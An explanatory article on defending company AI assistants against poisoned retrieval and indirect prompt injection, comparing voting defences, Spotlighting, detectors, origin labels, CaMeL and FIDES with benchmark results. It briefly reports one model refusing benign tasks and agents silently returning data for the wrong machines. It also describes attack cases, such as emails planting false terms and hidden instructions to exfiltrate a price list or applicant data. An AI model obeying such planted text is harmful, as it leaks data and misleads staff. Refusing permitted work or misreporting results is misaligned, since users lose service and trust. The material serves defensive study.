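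Chunks that don't answer the question add nothing to the correct answer's lead, and mistakes in genuine chunks reduce it. If two genuine chunks give 30 days, one gives 60 and one doesn't mention payment, 30 days leads by only one chunk. One planted chunk that repeats "60 days" would then create a tie.

Free-text answers are harder to count than votes, because "30 days" and "pay within thirty days of invoice" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones. Another version adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the separate runs.

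Xiang and colleagues found that the answer was guaranteed to stay correct for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, even if an attacker who knew the defence could write anything in one of ten passages. With five hostile passages in ten, no answers were guaranteed. The attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% for some attacks on ordinary RAG. But *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports a newer single-document attack that succeeded 20% to 43% of the time against a defence of this kind. The guaranteed figures are therefore a safer guide than results against known attacks.

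### The cost in ordinary accuracy

When there was no attack, RobustRAG matched ordinary RAG on most short questions in Xiang and colleagues' tests and lost at most 7 percentage points. It lost up to 15 points out of 100 on written biographies, and took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer. The loss is larger when an answer depends on several documents. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGSentinel* that RobustRAG lowered accuracy on such questions by 16 to 21 percentage points across three small models. In the payment example, a complete answer needs two policy chunks, one containing the 30-day rule and the other containing the rule that deposits on custom orders are due immediately.

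*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then writes the final answer from all the chosen documents together.

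The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with ten documents per question. The attack placed a hostile instruction in the top-ranked document.

| Method | Short questions, no attack | Short questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

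ReliabilityRAG lost almost no ordinary accuracy here. It may do less well on company policies, because the second model could classify "due at once" as contradicting "30 days" and discard the exception.

For larger sets of documents, Shen and colleagues draw many small random samples that favour higher-ranked documents. This works well unless a hostile document ranks high. In one test with a different model and 50 documents, accuracy was 72% both without an attack and with a hostile document ranked last, but it fell to 54% when the hostile document was ranked first. The weighted ranking in the payment example fails in the same way when the planted page gets into a source rated 0.90.

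### What the guarantees cover

Newer methods look for agreement in the numbers that models use to represent text, so they don't need a full answer from every chunk. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of chunks and keeps a group that is close to most of the others. RAGSentinel measures how each chunk shifts the internal state of a separate model and removes those that shift it in an unusual direction.

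| Method | Hostile chunks tolerated | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, simple vote | Fewer than the winning answer's lead among honest chunks | The answer to that question stays the same |
| ReliabilityRAG | Up to a fifth, or just under half if the second model never misjudges a contradiction | The chosen documents are all honest, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of documents grows |
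| PRA-RAG | As many as leave most groups free of hostile text | The combined representation of the text can shift only by a limited amount |
| RAGSentinel | Fewer than half | The software removes every hostile chunk, if hostile and honest chunks differ enough |

PRA-RAG can reach its limit while most chunks are still clean, because the limit depends on a majority of clean pairs. Five chunks form ten pairs. Six of these are clean if one chunk is hostile, but only three if two are. In a test with 20% of the retrieved text poisoned, Tan and colleagues report a 1% attack success rate and 71% accuracy.

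When one of ten chunks was hostile, RAGSentinel cut the attack success rate from 24–65% to 3–11%. Quan and colleagues call its ordinary accuracy competitive, but accuracy fell by 7 to 15 percentage points on one of their three models. When four or more of the ten chunks were hostile, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one.

These results come from different attacks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Xu and colleagues also found that researchers have tested few defences against attackers who know how the defence works. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that its multi-layer defence cut the success of a standard attack from 79% to 1%, but that attacks designed to defeat it exposed fundamental limits. Hostile text could mislead the reranking and the agreement check together, because both relied on the same retrieved documents.

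All the guarantees depend on how many hostile chunks the search returns, but none of them limits that number. Someone who can plant one wiki page can usually plant five, so an honest majority is plausible only if there is a limit on who can write to the sources.

### When sources disagree

Majority vote is a poor way to determine a company rule, even without an attacker. The four sources in the original example give terms of 30, 60, 14 and 45 days. These all contradict each other, so ReliabilityRAG would have to choose by rank. It would select the outdated wiki page if the sources were ranked by similarity, and the policy if they were ranked by trust. If the search also returned the onboarding guide that copied the wiki's 60-day term, "60 days" would win regardless of rank, because it would have two votes and each other answer would have one.

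Language models make a similar mistake when they read copies together. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media account. The researchers then strengthened the social media claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
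|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the text | 34 points |
| One account, with the same text twice | 30 points |
| Two accounts, named above a single copy | 6 points |

Repeating the text affected the models far more than the number of accounts behind it. In both cases with repeated text, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

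The company should therefore count copies of one claim as a single vote. It can find exact copies by matching hashes, but to identify a reworded copy it needs a provenance record that links the copy to the original. Hwang and colleagues' system gives each source one vote however many documents it holds, so an attacker can't gain votes by filling one source with copies. This rule wouldn't help if the wiki's error had spread to the mailbox, because the two sources would still get separate votes.

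Official sources can also be wrong. The policy archive is part of the policy library, so a single rating for the library would give the old 60-day term the same 0.95 as the current policy. The company should exclude replaced versions, since no weight makes an old rule partly correct. A low rating can also hide a correct source, such as an email from the finance director announcing a new term before anyone updates the library. Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and that outside interests can capture institutions.

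### Explaining a weighted ranking

Ratings can look more exact than the judgement behind them. In the first example, the planted page scores 0.740 if its source is rated 0.86, just below the policy's 0.741. If the source is rated 0.87, the page scores 0.748 and ranks above the policy. That 0.01 difference in rating would be hard to defend to an auditor.

Such fine distinctions may also be unnecessary. *Source-Aware Reranking* tried three sets of ratings on four questions. When the highest and lowest ratings were only 0.25 apart, the share of relevant documents rose from 50% to 55%. Gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 80%. The test was tiny, but it suggests that a few widely spaced levels could work as well as precise scores.

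A weighted ranking is harder to explain afterwards than a list of approved sources. An auditor checking a list needs to know whether the source was on it and who approved it. Weights mean the auditor also needs each chunk's similarity and rating, and the company's reason for choosing 0.90 over 0.80. Explaining a ranking is harder still if ratings change, either because smoothing lets a new document affect its neighbours' ratings or because the system adjusts ratings automatically. In one simulation, feedback from ten questions raised the rating for government sources from 0.90 to 0.995. With automatic adjustment, two employees who asked the same question on the same morning could get different rankings.

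Answers generated separately from each chunk are easier to explain, because the retrieval record can show that four chunks led to "30 days" and one to "10 days". The auditor doesn't have to estimate each chunk's influence. The keyword version of RobustRAG is an exception, because the model writes the final answer without the original passages.

A company can keep most of the benefit of weighting by using an allow-list to decide which sources to search and a few ranked levels to settle conflicts between them. For payment terms, the assistant would use the current policy first, turn to the wiki only if the policy library had no answer, and tell the user when it did. The auditor can check a reason such as "policies take precedence over wiki pages", whereas a comparison of scores, such as 0.741 against 0.430, only describes the calculation.

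If the policy and the wiki page disagree, the assistant should give the policy's 30 days and mention that the wiki page, which is two years old, says 60. The employee then has a reason to report the old page. If the policy is outdated instead, the employee still sees the other figure and can ask the finance team before signing a contract.

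## How can an assistant read untrusted text without obeying it?

The answer to the employee's question "What terms did we agree with this supplier?" is only in the mailbox, so the assistant has to read text that an outsider wrote. The company can try to stop the model from following instructions in that text, or it can limit what happens when the model does follow them. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model follows the injected instructions. It prefers deterministic defences but uses both kinds, because nobody yet knows how to detect injected instructions with certainty.

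### Marking text and training the model

Microsoft's Spotlighting alters retrieved text before the model reads it, and tells the model never to obey instructions in text altered that way. It has three modes:

| Mode | What the software does | How "14 days" reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a random marker before and after the text | `[x7f2] 14 days [x7f2]` |
| Datamarking | Puts a special character between the words | `14^days` |
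| Encoding | Converts the text to a standard code such as base64 | `MTQgZGF5cw==` |

The marker is random so that an attacker can't fake the end marker and make the text after it appear to be outside the email. Datamarking and encoding go further by making every part of the email look different from the company's own instructions. The modes differ in how easy they are to add, how well they protect and how much they affect the answer. Encoding can affect the answer because a model can make mistakes when it decodes text. All the modes depend on the model following its instructions about how to treat the marked or encoded text.

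Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by origin, which OpenAI researchers called an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The company's instructions come first, then the user's, and instructions in retrieved text have no authority. One training method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to the same input, one that does the user's task and one that follows a planted instruction, and makes the first more likely.

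Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which such training left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of what the model has learned to resist.

### Scanning chunks before the model reads them

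A detector is a separate program that checks retrieved text for hostile instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. When it flags text, the assistant has to block that text or take some other precaution.

The same sentence can be harmless in one document and hostile in another. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in a manual for disk software but not in a news article (Rai, 2026, *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*). Rai trained a small model to read the user's question together with the retrieved text and judge whether the two fit together. On 120 pairs of cases that shared a sentence, the model classified both cases correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 17.5% for a keyword filter and 54% for a widely used public classifier.

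On Rai's main test, the new detector caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless cases. Another public detector, Prompt-Guard-86M, caught 90% but flagged 69% of the harmless cases. A rate of 2.6% sounds low, but most questions at the company involve no attack. If staff ask 50,000 questions a day and 50 of them bring in a hostile chunk, the detector catches nearly all 50 and also raises about 1,300 false alarms:

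$$\frac{50 \times 0.994}{50 \times 0.994 + 49{,}950 \times 0.026} \approx 3.7\%$$

Only one alarm in 27 would be real. If the assistant blocked every flagged text, about 1,300 employees a day would get a worse answer because of a false alarm.

Rai's 99.4% is also probably too high, because the same model wrote the training and test examples. The detector missed nearly all the false passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain no instructions for it to find.

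### Carrying each token's origin inside the model

Marks and training leave the model to work out from words which text has authority. In September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, proposed recording the origin of each token inside the model itself. The company's software, which knows where each piece of text came from, gives every token one of four labels:

| Label | Origin | In the payment example |
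|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company's instructions | "Answer only from the supplied text" |
| 1 | The assistant's own words | The answer so far |
| 2 | The user and permitted content | The employee's question and the current policy |
| 3 | Untrusted external text | The supplier's email |

The model adds a learned signal for the label to each token's internal representation. Through the attention weights, the label also changes how much the model draws on that token. An ordinary model scores token *j* for its relevance to token *i* by comparing two vectors, **q** and **k**, of length *d*. The new model adds a number that depends only on the two tokens' labels, *r*:

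$$a_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

*B* starts at zero for most pairs and is strongly negative when the assistant's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones. The model converts the scores to weights with an exponential function, so a penalty of 5 multiplies a token's relative weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. An attacker can't change the email's label by rewording it.

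Zhang and colleagues adapted existing models in two stages. They first used about 105,000 ordinary examples to teach the models to work with the labels, then 60,200 examples to teach them to ignore untrusted text. They compared this method with other defences on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, using four sets of attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, lowest to highest of four sets |
|---|---|
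| None | 17.2% to 32.5% |
| Delimiters around the text | 4.1% to 22.4% |
| SecAlign | 0% to 6.9% |
| Similar training without origin labels | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 0% to 2.3% |
| Origin labels | 0% to 0.6% |

When the attention penalty was set to zero after training, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, so most of the protection came from the penalty. The tests also included attackers who could see the model's internal weights and tune their text against it. Two such attacks succeeded about half the time against the original model and less than 2% of the time against the new one.

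These results are less useful for RAG than they look, because the model suppresses everything with label 3, including facts. If the supplier's email has label 3, the assistant may be unable to report the 14-day term. If it has label 2, a hostile sentence in it has the same standing as the employee's question. In the training examples, the surrounding document had label 2 and only the planted instruction had label 3. An indexing program can't label an email that way, because it would need to know which sentence is hostile.

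Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models remained useful, and two of the three larger ones performed about as well as before or better. But the 805 prompts were general requests, so the check didn't measure how well the models answer from untrusted documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more labels, or penalising mixed sources less and pairing the model with a detector. A company also needs access to the model's weights to use the method, which rules out most commercial models unless their developers adopt it.

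### How often do current models obey?

Some recent models resist almost all planted instructions in fixed tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases with planted instructions on each of five models working in teams of agents. The attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Fable 5 also often refused tasks that contained no attack, perhaps because it recognised features of a well-known security test.

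OpenAI's figures for a newer model are similar. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its instruction ranking and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the model received 50 hostile chunks a day, all typical of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's test, it would obey about seven in a five-day week.

Tests with more determined attackers have produced worse results. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know*, describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded against all of them. The contestants also had to conceal the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the research paper on the competition, points out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, which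 may contain no sign of what else the agent did.

Models also failed in tests based on office work. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models on 147 hostile scenarios from seven industries, and every leading model failed most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Companies that sell AI security produced both benchmarks and chose difficult scenarios, so the failure rates don't predict how often models would fail with an ordinary mailbox. The results do show that a model can score almost perfectly on one test and still fail often on another.

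### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Part of the problem is sample size. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences, warns that no successes in 40 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of 8.8%. That figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which for zero successes in *n* runs is:

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

With 949 runs, the limit falls to 0.4%, but it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because of the attacks the benchmark used, rather than because it is immune to stronger ones.

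A real attacker can also try again. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a test in which one model attacks another, reads its responses and changes approach. When they counted only the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Even if the attacker learned nothing and each attempt had an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of:

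$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

An attacker outside the company usually can't see how its assistant responded to an email. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can buy it and practise attacks on it.

NIST, the US standards institute, concluded from its own experiments that evaluations need to adapt as defences do. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. The November *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan, whose attacking model, Shade, writes a new injection for each of 85 realistic tasks. This test is still biased because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so another company's model might resist the attacks better simply because they were not made for it.

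### Designs that assume the model will be deceived

A company can instead prevent the model that reads the email from choosing what the assistant does. In 2023, Willison suggested using two models to do this. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this pattern in CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al., 2025).

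In CaMeL, as Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, the planning model writes a short program from the user's request before anything fetches the data. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the payment term in the latest email from the supplier, Hartwell Packaging, and send it to the employee's manager. The program might look like this:

```
email = search_mailbox("latest from Hartwell Packaging")
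days = quarantined_model("payment term in days", email, whole_number)
send_email(to=manager, text="Hartwell's email gives a term of " + days + " days")
```

The email contains the false claim that the agreed term is 10 days, and hidden instructions to send the company's price list to an outside address. It passes through the system in five steps:

1. The planning model reads the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the program.
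2. The software runs the search and stores the email under the name `email`. It records that an outsider wrote it and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. The hidden instructions may deceive it, but it can only return a whole number.
4. Before anything leaves, the software checks that the recipient came from the employee's request and that the manager may read the result.
5. The manager receives a message that gives the term as 10 days.

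The price list stays where it is because the program has no step that opens or sends it, and the quarantined model can't add one, but the false number still gets through. If the employee had asked for a summary instead of a number, the email could also have caused the summary to include a request to change Hartwell's bank details, and the manager might have acted on that request.

The planning model in FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, works one step at a time instead of writing a complete program in advance. It can read trusted results directly. When a result is less trusted or more confidential than what the planner has already read, the software hides it behind a name such as `email_1`. The planner can pass that name to a tool or have a quarantined model extract an answer from the hidden result in a fixed format.

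The software then applies two rules to each action:

- **Trusted choice.** Only trusted text may lead to an action with consequences. For sending a message, a company can require the decision to send and the recipient to come from trusted text, while letting the message itself contain untrusted text.
- **Permitted readers.** Information may go only to people who are allowed to read everything it came from.

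For the second rule, FIDES can label each text with its permitted readers and keep only those whom all the inputs have in common:

$$\text{readers}(\text{summary}) = \text{readers}(\text{email}) \cap \text{readers}(\text{price list})$$

If all 20 purchasing staff may read the email but only five of them may read the price list, the assistant may send a summary of both only to those five. This rule alone wouldn't stop an outsider from making the assistant send a message, but it would keep the price list from reaching anyone outside that group of five.

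The rules also block some legitimate requests. Suppose the employee says, "Reply to the accounts address in Hartwell's email." The recipient's address would then come from an outsider's text, so the software has to refuse or ask the employee to approve the address. Microsoft already uses a form of approval in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval tire people, who may then approve a hostile address.

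A company can relax the rules for answers too small to carry an instruction. FIDES records the format of each answer with its label, so a company could let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an action. An attacker could then choose only between yes and no. That is harmless if the question is whether the email mentions a delivery date, but not if the question is whether to release a payment.

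### What these designs cost

FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when its rules were on, but attacks got through every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, when the rules were off. Dividing the work between two models is therefore not enough without checks on actions. FIDES with its rules on completed 8% more tasks than a simple planner under the same rules when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The simple planner reads untrusted results directly, so the rules bar it from many later actions.

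Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures happened because the program was fixed before the assistant had seen any data. If Hartwell's email says that the terms are in an attached contract, an ordinary assistant can open the contract, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already included that step.

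The program must also know the format of each tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions. A company would do this once for each set of tools.

### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its protection can fail when several agents work together. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a second agent to search a database of job applicants, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary inside its written request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Instructions hidden in the database then led the third agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

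Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes the coordinator send instructions and data separately, and the software refuses any written request that contains retrieved text. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in the same 949 test cases:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
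| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL had crossed from one agent to another in this way. The stricter version lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue more broadly that separate defences rarely combine into a secure system.

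The test again uses fixed attacks, but the case for safety here doesn't rest only on those results. If the software enforces the rules correctly, an attacker who finds better wording still can't add a step to the program. Enforcement isn't fully correct, however, because CaMeL's label tracker can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which part of a program runs, and multi-CaMeL inherits the fault.

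Untrusted text can also affect which of the program's existing steps run. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to alert the finance director if Hartwell's term is under 30 days. A false number can trigger or suppress the alert even though the program is what the employee wanted. FIDES has a similar gap, because someone who can see which actions the assistant takes may be able to infer private information from them.

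### What happens when a label is wrong

These designs depend on the retrieval software to say where text came from, and copying can erase that origin. Suppose the hostile email ends up in the index with the label "policy library":

| Defence | Effect of the wrong label |
|---|---|
| Detector | None, if it scans every chunk |
| Spotlighting | The email reaches the model unmarked |
| Origin labels inside the model | The email has the same standing as the employee's question |
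| CaMeL, single agent | The email still can't add steps, but an address in it may pass the check on recipients |
| FIDES | The planning model reads the email directly, and may follow its instructions |

This labeling error does less harm in CaMeL, which keeps all retrieved text away from the planning model regardless of its label. FIDES hides text only when its label requires it, so it is more flexible but depends more on the labels. A company that uses FIDES should therefore treat text without a reliable origin as untrusted.

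Labels also need to describe what a document covers. In the maintenance tests, some agents returned data for similar machines or dates when they could not find the data requested. The main program carried on because nobody had written a check for this. The assistant could similarly retrieve the payment terms rule for existing suppliers when the employee asked about new ones.

### Wrong answers that trigger no action

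Answering "What are our payment terms for new suppliers?" involves no email, payment or file change. FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as having no consequences, and applies its rules only before the assistant uses a tool. If the wiki lists 60 days, or a supplier has planted "10 days", the assistant can repeat the figure without breaking either rule, and the employee can then write it into a contract.

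Costa and colleagues say a company can also apply the rules to replies. The assistant could then refuse to state a payment term that came from untrusted text, or show the source beside the term. But a trusted document can also be wrong, like the outdated policy in the archive, and readers couldn't detect the error from a label on its author.

### Should a company restrict sources or contain actions?

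One view is that restricting sources becomes secondary once the software limits what the assistant can do. Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that they do no damage. This approach works for the mailbox, which the company can't close to outsiders without losing the supplier's emails. An allow-list can't separate the honest emails from the hostile ones, but a rule limiting who the assistant can send the price list to protects it in either case.

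One objection to making containment the main defence is that it reduces the assistant's usefulness too much. The drop of 13 to 22 points in CaMeL's tests is large, and Girrens and Wang's system lost nearly half its completed tasks when it enforced its labels. A company that finds the rules too restrictive may switch them off, or add so many exceptions that the rules protect little. This objection may weaken as models improve, because the strongest models lost the least. It is also weaker for simple jobs, since a request with a known recipient and known steps fits the rules well.

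The stronger objection is that containment protects against harmful actions but not harmful answers, and better planning models won't change that. The choice of sources matters more than the rules on tools for an assistant that only answers policy questions, while containment matters more for one that reads the mailbox and sends messages. Even when the assistant only answers questions, the company still has to stop its answers from leaking data through links and images, as happened in EchoLeak.

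Restricting sources can also make containment less limiting, because the rules interfere less often when the assistant can complete more of a task from sources labeled as trusted. Under FIDES, the planning model can read a trusted policy directly, notice that deposits on custom orders have a separate rule, and decide to look that rule up. It can't follow a cross-reference in a supplier's email the same way, because an outsider would then be choosing the next step.
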